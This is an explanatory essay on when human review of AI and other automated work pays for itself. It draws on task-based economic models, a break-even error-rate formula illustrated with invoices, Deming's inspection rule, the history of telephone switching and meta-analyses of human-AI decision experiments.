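# Whether Automated Tasks Still Need Human Oversight

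## The argument and what it assumes

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people used to do. Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can detect, correct, stop or answer for what an automated system does. For much of industrial history, a firm that bought a machine also paid someone to mind it. AI systems now draft reports, build spreadsheets and analyse data, and it is an open question whether paying someone to oversee them is still worthwhile.

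One argument in the economics of AI holds that once a machine can do a task, nobody has to stay behind, either to do the task or to check it. A task here is a unit of work with an output that can be right or wrong, such as preparing one invoice. A job bundles many tasks. In its strongest form the argument has four steps:

1. A machine can produce the output.
2. The machine's errors are rare enough, or cheap enough, to leave unreviewed.
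3. A person who reviewed the output would not catch enough of the errors to repay the cost of reviewing.
4. Nobody wants anything else from the person, such as a signature or human contact.

If all four premises hold, paying a person adds only cost. That conclusion follows from the premises, and for some tasks they are plainly true. The middle two are easy to confuse, though. If a system makes costly errors that no reviewer would notice, paying a reviewer wastes money, but it doesn't follow that the firm should run the system without one. It might do better to leave the task with people.

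People draw two conclusions from this argument. The modest one is that a particular task needs no human. The sweeping one is that human labour is unnecessary, which would require the four steps to hold for every task anyone will pay for. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton conflated the two in 2016 when he advised people to stop training radiologists.

Restrepo (2025) gives a serious economic version of the sweeping conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*. He models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into all the kinds of work people do. As computing power grows without limit, labour's share of national income falls to zero, but wages do not. A worker still saves computing power that the economy could use elsewhere, so pay settles at or below the cost of the computing needed to replace that worker. Restrepo writes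 that AGI "does not render labor redundant", and he allows that some work may stay with people because the computing has better uses. He assumes from the start that AGI systems run without human input or guidance, so his result can't count as evidence that oversight is unnecessary.

### Four meanings of "automatable"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the ambiguity of the word "automatable". It can mean that a machine can do the task at all, that it does the task as accurately as a person on average, that it does the task more cheaply than a person, or that its output is safe to use unchecked. Only the last meaning removes the need for a reviewer. As Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, much of the early research on AI and jobs used the first meaning, measuring a task's exposure to automation by whether the technology could perform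 it.

A well-known test of AI on office work shows how the meanings overlap. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, modelled on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from models and from professionals. They rated 47.6 percent of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, as good as the professional's or better.

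The argument then jumps quickly from one conclusion to the next. The model produced a finished spreadsheet, so a machine can do the task. Its work is as good as a professional's about half the time, so it is roughly as good as a person. It costs less than a professional, so the firm should use it. The firm would have sent out the professional's spreadsheet without checking it, so it can do the same with the model's.

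Every step of the argument after the first goes beyond the evidence. The experts chose the work they preferred, judging style and formatting as well as correctness. Two workers can also be equally good on average but fail in different ways, one through small slips and the other by occasionally making up a figure. All the models in the test sometimes invented data or miscalculated. The main savings estimate of Patwardhan and colleagues includes human review. It assumes that an expert reviews the model's output, tries again if it is poor, and does the task by hand if nothing usable appears. Reviewing also takes substantial work, since graders spent over an hour on average on a single comparison.

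Models have improved since 2025, but a higher win rate would still not mean they are safe to leave unsupervised, because doing as well as a person on average is a lower standard. Meeting the higher standard may be expensive, since near-perfect accuracy costs disproportionately more than good accuracy.

### The task model

The economic support for the argument comes from the task model, the framework most economists now use to study automation. In this model, production consists of many tasks, and a firm does each one with either labour or capital (machines and software), whichever is cheaper. *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) uses an early version to explain why labour-saving inventions catch on only in countries with high productivity. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) gives a simple form of the rule. If a worker makes one unit of a good at wage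 w, and a machine that makes one unit costs k, with R covering interest and depreciation, producers use the machine only if Rk ≤ w. A working machine can therefore go unused for years where wages are low.

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers take over routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules. They wrote output as Q = (L + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where L is routine labour, C is computer capital, N is nonroutine labour and β is a number between zero and one. Because L and C are added together, one unit of computer capital can replace one unit of routine labour without reducing output. Autor and colleagues expected computers to raise the demand for people who respond to discrepancies, but they counted that as a separate, nonroutine task.

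In Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), automation displaces workers by moving tasks from labour to capital, while the creation of new tasks for people counteracts this displacement. Restrepo's review of this literature, *Automation* (2023), explicitly treats machine and worker as "perfect substitutes" within a single task, giving the example of a robot and a human welding car parts. With one kind of worker, the amount of the task that gets done is y = aL + bK, where L is labour, K is capital built for that task, and a and b are their productivities. The task passes to the machine when producing a unit by machine is cheaper than using a worker.

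That sum treats all machine output as finished, with no term for a bad weld or the person who inspects it. An economist could lower b to allow for spoiled units, but that only works if somebody finds them before they do harm. Leaving out errors and inspection is sensible for studying wages across a whole economy, which is the model's purpose. But it makes the model a poor basis for deciding whether to keep a reviewer, because the model already assumes that machine output needs no review. Restrepo mentions in a footnote that one could relax this assumption, because some machines need other workers to tend them and some customers may prefer dealing with a human.

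Newer economic models account for the work of checking. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) object that most economic models assume cheap machine output turns directly into value. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, and one of their categories covers work that is cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify. A firm may profit from leaving such work unchecked while other people bear the damage. A reviewer wouldn't repay the cost even though the errors are harmful, so steps 2 and 3 need not both hold. A theoretical model cannot settle how many real tasks belong in this category, which is an empirical question.

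Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, break work into steps and let the firm choose whether a person or AI does each. In their example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI might do the middle three steps, leaving the data scientist to check only the draft. That check takes the same effort however many steps come before it, so the firm has a reason to hand over neighbouring steps as well, even some that a person would do better in isolation, though a longer chain is less likely to come out right. Because Demirer and colleagues assume that a human verifies the end of every chain, they can explain why checks become fewer but not whether the final check could be dropped.

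### Doing, checking and answering

The data scientist's position shows why "a human is involved" is too vague to be useful. Software did the analysis and the data scientist checked the report. If the firm loses money on it, someone has to explain the decision and put it right, and that may be a manager who never opened the file. Doing a task, checking it and answering for it are separate roles that can fall to different people. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes workers in medicine, finance and law as handing execution to AI while keeping responsibility. A worker can do the task by hand, delegate it and verify the result, or delegate it without verifying. The worker is answerable in all three cases, but only verifying gives them a chance to catch the machine's mistakes.

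Checking also takes several forms. In case-by-case checking, a person reviews each output before it takes effect, as when an editor reads every article before publication. The time spent checking grows in proportion to the volume of work.

Supervision with power to intervene is looser than requiring a person to approve each action. The person watches the running system and can stop or override it, as a pilot does with an autopilot. This kind of oversight depends on the person noticing trouble in time to act.

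In a sampling audit, a person reviews a random sample of outputs to estimate what share of all outputs are wrong. If an auditor checks 1,000 outputs and finds 10 errors, the error rate is about 1 percent, and very probably between 0.5 and 1.8 percent, whether the system produced a hundred thousand outputs or a hundred million. Audits are therefore cheap at scale, because the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of outputs. But they don't help people affected by errors outside the sample, and they can easily miss rare disasters. An error that occurs once in 100,000 outputs has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000.

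A firm that stops reviewing each case has not necessarily ended human oversight. The argument is most plausible as an objection to case-by-case checking.

### Telephone switching

The argument has been right before. In the early decades of the telephone, a caller asked an operator for a number, and the operator connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Today machines connect calls, and nobody reviews each connection.

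The errors are easy to notice and fix, which explains a lot of this. A caller who reaches a wrong number usually knows within seconds and can hang up and dial again. *Automatic Intercept System* (Byrne, Winckelmann and Wolfe, 1974) describes equipment that made some failures even clearer by telling callers to a dead number which number they had reached and why it was out of service. Operators had made mistakes too, and *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) recounts that the independent companies that first sold automatic service advertised it partly as a way to avoid them. The machine did not have to be nearly perfect, only as good as the operators, because the remaining errors did little damage.

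Callers still check their own calls, without pay, and they also took over part of the operator's work by dialling. The company's oversight moved from single calls to the network as a whole. Bell Laboratories' *1969-70 Connection Survey* (1971) measured the transmission quality of a random sample of long-distance calls, which made it a sampling audit in the strict sense. Later the FCC, the US communications regulator, collected figures such as the percentage of calls that encountered equipment failure or blocking.

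Even so, the change took almost ninety years. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) traces it from the invention of mechanical switching in 1889, through the first dial telephones at AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, in 1919, to the conversion of AT&T's last manual exchange in 1978. The early delay was partly technical, because the machines did not match operators on speed and error rates until the late 1910s. But operators did much more than connect calls. They timed calls and wrote the billing tickets, helped callers who had the wrong number, and summoned the police in an emergency. AT&T had to find another way to do each of these tasks. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, win regulators' approval for new prices, and teach the public to dial. Callers in big cities had been asking for exchanges by name, which a dial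 with ten digits could not handle until letters were printed beside the numbers.

After that, the pace of adoption depended on cost. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so manual switching became unmanageable in large cities long before it did in small towns. In Feigenbaum and Gross's data, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities had at least some automatic switching by 1940, compared with 7 percent of those outside the top five hundred. Price gives most weight to the rise in operators' wages around the First World War, which would fit Zeira's rule. Wages also appear in AT&T's own records, but Feigenbaum and Gross find no sign that cities with tighter labour markets for young women converted sooner, and market size predicts the order of conversion far better.

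Telephone companies also still needed operators after the switch to automation. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators in the big cities. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by nearly half after the switch, and companies kept the rest for long-distance, information and emergency calls. The number of managers and quality-control staff grew, from a small base. Nationally, according to Price, the number of operators kept rising with demand for telephone service, from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 at mid-century, then fell to 40,000 by 1984. The occupation eventually almost vanished, but the wider conclusion that there would be no work for the women who might have filled those jobs did not hold. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, find that young women who reached working age after the switch were no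 less likely to have a job.

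## When checking an automated task is worth its cost

Checking an automated task is worth paying for when the losses it prevents exceed what it costs. Listening in on every telephone call to catch wrong numbers, for example, would have cost more than the wrong numbers did.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose a system handles many similar cases and gets a share p of them wrong. A wrong output that takes effect costs the firm L on average. Reviewing a case costs c. The reviewer notices a share d of the wrong outputs, and each of those costs r to repair. The reviewer also mistakenly changes a correct output with probability f, which costs the firm F.

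Without a reviewer, the expected loss per case is p·L. With one, the firm pays c for the review, p·d·r for repairs, p·(1 − d)·L for the errors that the reviewer misses, and (1 − p)·f·F for the good outputs that the reviewer spoils. Comparing the two totals gives the break-even rule. Checking pays when

p·d·(L − r) > c + (1 − p)·f·F

In a hypothetical automated invoicing system, an uncaught error costs $2,000, repairing a caught one costs $50, a reviewer catches 70 percent of errors, and each review costs $10. If the reviewer never spoils a good invoice, checking saves an average of 0.7 × $1,950 = $1,365 per wrong invoice, before the cost of reviewing. Reviewing every invoice therefore breaks even at an error rate of 10/1,365, or about one invoice in 137 (0.73 percent), and saves money at any higher rate.

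Now suppose the reviewer wrongly changes 1 percent of the correct invoices, and each wrong change costs $500. That adds almost $5 to the average cost of a review and raises the break-even rate to about 1.1 percent. This extra cost doesn't shrink as the system improves, because the reviewer would still wrongly change 1 percent of a perfect system's invoices.

The break-even error rate also depends heavily on the other inputs. If reviewing an invoice took an hour and cost $60, the rate would be 4.4 percent. The rate also depends on whose losses are counted. If customers bear nine-tenths of the $2,000, the firm loses only $200 per error and has no financial reason to check until 9.5 percent of invoices are wrong. Including the customers' losses would justify a reviewer at a far lower error rate.

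The rule compares a checked machine with an unchecked one and leaves out the option of not using the machine. Suppose the errors are so well hidden that a reviewer notices only one in twenty. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 10.3 percent, so if 5 percent of invoices are wrong, the reviewer isn't worth paying. But the unchecked system's errors cost the firm an average of $100 per invoice. A clerk who prepares invoices for $40 each and gets 1 percent of them wrong costs $60 per invoice, including errors, so the firm should keep the clerk.

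### Deming's all-or-none rule

Long before AI, manufacturers faced a version of this problem when deciding whether to test each purchased part on arrival or send parts straight to the production line. The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in *Out of the Crisis* that, under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is always to inspect every part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the rule. If k1 is the cost of inspecting one part, k2 the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad part, and p the average share of bad parts, the company should inspect every part when p is above k1/k2 and none when it is below. This is the break-even rule for a perfect inspector, with d = 1, f = 0, c = k1, and L − r = k2.

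One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost $0.30 and repairing a finished set cost $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1 percent of the circuits were bad. Only 0.015 percent were, so with 60 circuits in each set, the company was wasting nearly $18 per television. In his department-store example, by contrast, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so an error rate of just 0.1 percent justified checking every transaction.

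Checking either every part or none is best because nothing distinguishes one part from the next. If checking one part saves more than it costs, so does checking any other, and checking half of them saves only half as much.

AI outputs are rarely this uniform. Suppose 0.5 percent of invoices are wrong overall, which is below the break-even rate. If 90 percent of them are routine and have an error rate of 0.1 percent, the other 10 percent, which are harder, must have an error rate of 4.1 percent. Reviewing only the harder invoices gains the firm about $46 per invoice reviewed, while reviewing the routine ones loses money. The all-or-none rule still holds within each group, but the firm must be able to tell the groups apart before it knows which outputs are wrong.

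Deming also assumed that the company tests every finished product, so it always finds a bad part and knows what the repair will cost. Much office work has no such test, so a wrong figure in a report may go unnoticed for a year or forever. This makes L much harder to estimate than the cost of dismantling a television.

Deming's other main condition is that the process must be stable. Papadakis, a specialist in industrial inspection, stresses that the criterion holds only if the company monitors the process continuously and keeps out batches made while it was out of control. Deming hoped that manufacturers would improve their processes until they could stop inspecting everything. In the factory cases Papadakis analysed, companies saved money by inspecting everything when the criterion called for it, but in several cases the process did not improve enough over a long period, and full inspection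 remained necessary indefinitely. SPC for Excel cautions that even when the rule favours no inspection, the company must keep sampling to confirm that the supplier's process is still stable.

### How well a firm must know the error rate

The rule requires an estimate of p, the true error rate, and for a new system that estimate has to come from an audit. If a firm audits n randomly chosen cases, the chance that all of them are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent once n × p exceeds about 3. A firm that finds no errors can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

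Drug researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975, and regulatory guidance now relies on it. In the invoice example, the firm would need about 410 error-free cases to bring the upper limit down to 0.73 percent.

A good system can easily fail this test. A system with an error rate of 0.2 percent, well below break-even, has only a 44 percent chance of getting through 410 cases without an error. A single error raises the number of cases needed to about 650.

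The auditors can also miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If auditors notice only 70 percent of wrong invoices, the firm needs about 585 clean cases instead of 410.

To decide only whether to keep a reviewer, the firm can count the errors the reviewer catches instead of estimating p. An error the reviewer would miss costs the same with or without the review, so only the product p·d matters. In the example, ignoring spoiled invoices, a reviewer is worth paying for if they catch more than one error per 195 invoices. A firm that already reviews every case can get the rate of caught errors from its own records at little extra cost.

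The number of clean cases required depends heavily on the stakes. Each row below changes one input of the invoice example, assuming auditors catch every error.

| Change to the example | Break-even error rate | Clean audited cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73% | 410 |
| Reviewer spoils 1% of correct invoices, at $500 each | 1.1% | 275 |
| Reviewer catches 35% of errors | 1.5% | 205 |
| Review costs $60 | 4.4% | 70 |
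| Uncaught error costs $200 | 9.5% | 32 |
| Uncaught error costs $20,000 | 0.07% | 4,200 |

If an error costs ten times as much, dropping the reviewer therefore requires ten times as much evidence. The calculation also treats L as a steady average, which poorly describes tasks where most errors are trivial and a few are ruinous. Suppose one invoice in 10,000 sends $1 million to the wrong account. These errors alone cost an average of $100 per invoice, ten times the price of a review, yet an audit of 410 invoices has a 96 percent chance of containing none.

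*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) breaks expected loss into three factors: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. The second factor depends on how quickly someone can detect a failure and stop the system. Their example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software in 2012. The error reactivated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. People could not have reviewed each trade at that speed, but a faster way to stop the system might have saved most of the money. Srivastava and Sah put the saving from better oversight at 83 percent, but they assumed the key probability behind that figure, so the case is better evidence that oversight reduces losses than it is for the size of the reduction.

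An audit only describes the system as it was when the auditors drew the sample. If the provider then replaces the model, or customers start sending a new kind of document, those 410 clean cases may no longer reflect the system's error rate. Continued sampling can reveal this drift, but slowly. If the error rate jumps to 2 percent and the firm samples 50 invoices a week, it has a 36 percent chance of seeing no errors in the first week.

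The sample also has to resemble the work. A firm that audits only tidy invoices from long-standing suppliers learns little about handwritten ones from new suppliers. Including every type of invoice in the sample only partly solves this. If the 410 invoices fall evenly into ten types, each type has 41 cases without errors, and the upper limit on its error rate is 7.3 percent.

### Spreading a fixed checking budget

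Firms often have a fixed number of reviewers and many automated tasks, some much less reliable than others. If the aim is to prevent losses, each hour of review should go where it saves the most, which means ranking tasks by p·d·(L − r)/c. A more reliable task can rank above a less reliable one. With the figures above, reviewing an invoice from a system that gets 2 percent wrong saves $27.30 on average, while reviewing marketing copy that is wrong 10 percent of the time, where an uncaught error costs $100, saves $3.50.

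That ranking again requires error rates that the firm may not know. It could pay for a separate pilot study of every task, or it could learn the rates as it goes. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method for learning them as it goes, for cases where AI makes cheap predictions for many tasks and people supply a limited number of correct answers. The goal is to estimate an average for each task as accurately as possible, such as the average answer to each question in a customer survey.

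If the firm already knew how difficult each task was, it could follow a rule that goes back to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934. The number of human answers for a task should be proportional to √(w·A/c), where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of one answer, and A is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. The rule uses a square root because each further answer to the same question adds less information than the one before, so a task with four times the unexplained variation gets only twice as many answers.

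Because A is unknown at the start, Ye and colleagues estimate it from the same human answers they use to correct the AI. Their method assigns the next human answer to whichever task might benefit most, and uncertainty about a task makes it more likely to be checked again. In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of dividing human answers evenly among tasks, with up to 22.7 percent fewer answers. On a real survey with 68 questions and more than 2,000 respondents, the saving was at most 4.5 percent.

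The small saving on real data suggests that an even split is a reasonable starting point unless tasks differ greatly in importance, cost or difficulty. The method improves sampling audits. A firm can use it to find where its AI is inaccurate on average, but not to catch individual errors, and the audited cases must come from the same population as the rest.

### Work with many steps

Errors accumulate when a task has several steps. If every step must succeed and failures are independent, a process whose steps each succeed 99 percent of the time gives a correct result 90.4 percent of the time with ten steps and 81.8 percent of the time with twenty. A twenty-step invoice process would stay below the break-even error rate of 0.73 percent only if each step failed no more than about once in 2,700 attempts.

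The assumption that steps fail independently is rough, and it can make long chains look less reliable than they are. One misinterpreted instruction may cause errors at several steps of the same run, so the same number of errors affects fewer runs. Some systems also test their own work and fix early mistakes before they affect later steps.

Operations researchers have studied where to put inspectors along a production line. *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* extends the all-or-none result to a series of manufacturing stages. Under certain conditions, the cheapest plan is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* shows that inspectors' average error rate can significantly change how many inspection points a line should have and where they should go, while variation around that average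 makes little difference.

Demirer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to chains of AI steps in which a person checks only the last one. If the result is wrong, the AI reruns the whole chain until it succeeds. If each attempt takes the person time t, and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the person's expected time is t/(q₁ × q₂ × …). A chain of ten steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time needs 1.11 attempts on average, so the person makes 1.11 checks per finished result, compared with about ten if they checked every step.

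The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues imagine a ten-step job in which each step takes five units of time by hand or one unit to manage with AI. AI always succeeds at the five easy steps but succeeds at the five hard ones only one time in ten. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best arrangement takes 30 units. If the easy steps come first, AI can do them as one chain with one check, and the job takes 26 units.

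As AI improves, checkpoints can disappear abruptly. In another example, a specialist does a short step that is hard for AI, and a less skilled worker does a long step that is easy for AI. AI quality, α, is the probability that AI completes a step of standard difficulty. AI succeeds at the easy step with probability α and at the hard one with probability α⁶.

When α is below 0.25, people do both steps, at a total labour cost of 18. Between 0.25 and about 0.77, AI does the easy step, and the cost falls gradually to about 12.5. Above about 0.77, it is cheaper for AI to run both steps as a chain and for the less skilled worker to check the result. This removes both the specialist's step and the handover after it, and the cost falls quickly, to about 4.2 at α = 0.9 and 2 at α = 1. A firm that kept its specialist through years of improving AI could find that one more small improvement makes the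 role uneconomic.

This result assumes that the worker catches every failure. At α = 0.77, the two-step chain succeeds only 16 percent of the time, so the worker rejects about five bad results for every good one accepted. If the worker caught only 70 percent of the bad results, as in the invoice example, about 61 percent of the accepted results would be wrong. With a ten-step chain at 99 percent per step and the same catch rate, about 3 percent would be wrong. The switch to longer chains should therefore come later than the model implies wherever mistakes are hard to see.

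The assumption that a longer chain takes no more effort to check is plausible for a computer program with thorough tests. It is less plausible for a report, because a person who didn't fetch the data may have to trace the figures to their source to notice that the AI used the wrong file.

A test of the model combined a US government catalogue of occupational tasks with records of how people used Anthropic's Claude, and used a GPT model to put each occupation's tasks in order. Steps done by AI tended to be adjacent. Similar steps were also more likely to be done by AI in occupations where AI did the neighbouring steps. This supports the idea that people hand over work in blocks, but it doesn't show that checkpoints disappear suddenly or that the people at the end of the chain catch errors.

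The break-even rule suggests that the final check will often be worth keeping, because removing the intermediate checks lets more errors reach the end. In a chain of ten steps that are each 99 percent reliable, 9.6 percent of results are wrong on the first attempt, about thirteen times the break-even rate in the invoice example.

### The rising cost of accuracy

A firm can also reduce errors by paying for a better system. Li and colleagues ask how much accuracy is worth buying, and therefore how much of a task a firm should automate. They start from the scaling laws of machine learning, which describe how accuracy improves with more data, more computing power and larger models. The improvements are predictable, but each costs more than the last.

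In this framework, a firm keeps paying for accuracy as long as the labour it saves is worth more than the extra cost. If the fixed cost of building a system exceeds the value of all the labour it could save, the firm doesn't automate. If further accuracy starts to cost more than it saves before the system is as accurate as a typical worker, the firm stops improving the system and people do the rest, which is partial automation. If the system reaches that accuracy first, the firm automates the task fully.

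To measure how much labour a partly accurate system saves, Li and colleagues treat a task as a matter of reducing uncertainty. Someone inspecting a part starts out not knowing whether it is sound and ends up nearly sure. The share of labour saved is

(H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the AI has given its answer, and H_req is what remains after a typical worker has finished. If the AI removes four-fifths of the uncertainty that a worker would remove, it saves four-fifths of the worker's time. The formula rests on psychological experiments in which people took longer to choose as the uncertainty of the choice grew. It is a strong assumption for office work, where the last doubtful fifth of a task can take most of the day.

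Li and colleagues estimated the cost of accuracy by training an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of task complexity, data and model size, with up to 88 million parameters (adjustable numbers). For a task with two possible answers, a small system could replace 80 percent of the labour. Using four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times larger raised that to 91 percent. With 500 possible answers, the same increases raised the share from 35 to 75 percent. Automating the last few percent of a simple task can therefore cost more than automating most of the rest.

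They then applied the framework to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting luggage or identifying animals, across 263 US occupations. In late 2023 they surveyed 3,778 people through the online platform Prolific about how often workers make mistakes at these tasks. The respondents were members of an online panel who chose an occupation they knew, though the paper calls them domain experts. Each task's figures are averages of about ten answers. GPT-4o estimated how many separate judgements each task requires and how many possible answers each judgement has, and five researchers reviewed the estimates.

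When each firm has to build its own system, automation is worthwhile for only 10.8 percent of the pay for these visual tasks. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. Nearly all of it would be in large companies, since more than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing. A small company can't recover the cost of development from the few hours of labour it would save.

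The result reverses when firms share a system. If one provider could serve every firm in the economy, automation would be worthwhile for 99.6 percent of the pay, with full automation accounting for 95.8 percentage points. Sharing only within a narrowly defined industry would bring the total to 96.7 percent. In Li and colleagues' results, partial automation is cheapest in the long run mainly for firms that build systems alone, although they present it as often the cheapest outcome. They regard economy-wide sharing as an upper bound, and even then the savings would be less than 4 percent of all US pay because most work isn't visual.

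Complexity still matters when firms share systems. Li and colleagues estimate that if each industry shared one system, automation could take over about 24 percent of airport security screeners' work, nearly all of it through full automation. Zoologists spend about 13 percent of their time on two visual tasks, each with more than 250 possible answers. Automation would take over less than half of that time, and neither task would be fully automated.

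These percentages don't transfer directly to the general models of late 2026, because Li and colleagues studied small systems that a firm trains for one narrow task. A general model already has most of its abilities when a firm starts using it, and its developer spreads the cost over millions of users and many kinds of work. This is much closer to the shared case than to a firm building alone. Li and colleagues left very large models out of their calculations, but note that such models would easily reach full automation on tasks of reasonable complexity.

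The method also suits some tasks better than others. Identifying a species means choosing from a list, so a researcher can count the possible answers. Writing a contract or completing a week-long software project has no such list, and the uncertainty formula gives no obvious way to measure how much uncertainty remains. Diminishing returns to accuracy probably still apply, since researchers have found them in language models too. But the point at which more accuracy stops being worth the money will differ, and it will shift as prices fall.

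A task can also count as fully automated in this study and still need checking. Li and colleagues count the labour a firm saves but not the cost of the remaining errors, and they leave payoffs that depend on errors to future work. If workers and the machine both get 3 percent of invoices wrong, the task would count as fully automated. By the break-even rule, the firm in the invoice example should still pay someone to check the machine's work, just as it should have paid someone to check the workers'.

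A developer can spread the cost of training a model over all its customers, but sharing the model does less to reduce the cost of finding out how well it works for a particular firm. Evidence from a large retailer's invoices may not apply to a small builder's. A company that sends 200 invoices a year would need about two years to collect 410 clean cases, and the provider may well have replaced the model by then.

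## Whether people improve on AI decisions in experiments

The break-even rule takes as given the share of errors a reviewer catches and the share of correct outputs they spoil. Experiments can measure the net effect of the two by comparing an AI's decisions alone with the decisions people make after seeing its answers.

### Choosing the right comparison

Many experiments instead compare people who have an AI's help with people who don't. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool for its doctors needs that comparison, but can't learn from it whether a doctor should review the tool's diagnoses. Suppose doctors are right in 60 percent of cases on their own and 75 percent with the tool, while the tool alone is right in 85 percent. The tool then helps the doctors, but the diagnoses are less accurate when a doctor reviews them than when the tool works alone.

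A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI gets a share a of yes-or-no decisions right. A reviewer who sees its answers corrects a share d of the wrong ones and reverses a share f of the right ones. The share of correct decisions is then

a + (1 − a)·d − a·f

so the reviewer raises accuracy only if (1 − a)·d > a·f. This is the break-even rule for a reviewer who works for free, when every mistake costs the same.

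The condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers they could wrongly change. If a reviewer corrects 70 percent of errors and the AI is 75 percent accurate, the reviewer improves accuracy as long as they reverse fewer than 23 percent of the AI's right answers. That limit falls to 3.7 percent when the AI is 95 percent accurate, and to 0.7 percent when it is 99 percent accurate.

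Most experiments count errors without weighting them by cost. A reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy could still be worth paying if they reliably stop rare million-dollar mistakes, and accuracy results can't rule that out.

### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The AI systems tested are now several generations old, so the pattern in the results matters more than the averages.

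To compare experiments that used different measures, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did much better than people alone, with an average g of +0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with an average g of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

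When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was more accurate.

One research team in the sample ran the same experiment on several tasks and found that people lowered the AI's accuracy on one and raised it on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI's advice 69 percent. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI's advice 90 percent. By the formula above, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors on birds. On hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more if they also corrected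 some errors.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits both cases. If they are right, human review would probably help least at the firms most tempted to automate a task fully, because those are the firms whose AI already outperforms their staff.

The results varied widely around the averages. About 98 percent of the variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only some of it, in part by the type of task. Most of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In those, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. About a tenth came from tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image. In those, the combination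 did better by 0.19, although with only 34 results this could be due to chance. Much of the office work that firms now give to AI, such as drafting reports, is closer to the second kind of task, so the evidence against human involvement is weakest there.

Most of the experiments also tested the same arrangement, in which the person and the AI each make the whole decision and the person's choice is final. Only three divided the work between the person and the AI in advance.

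### Learning when to trust the AI

People can hardly learn when an AI is unreliable if they never find out when it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis for anything that would have helped participants learn. The typical study was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers.

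With feedback, people using AI did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (+0.12). Without feedback, they did worse (−0.17). The evidence for a difference is weak, since the plausible range for the gap runs from just below zero to 0.69. The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI also explained its answers. People given explanations without feedback did clearly worse (−0.31), while those given both did better (+0.30), though the estimate for both rests on only 24 results and its range includes zero. Explanations may make an AI's answers more persuasive whether or not the answers are right, and people may learn which explanations to believe only through feedback.

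None of the 74 studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is between different studies with different tasks. The direction of the results did not change when Berger and colleagues adjusted for each factor in the original meta-analysis, one at a time. They still consider the evidence correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

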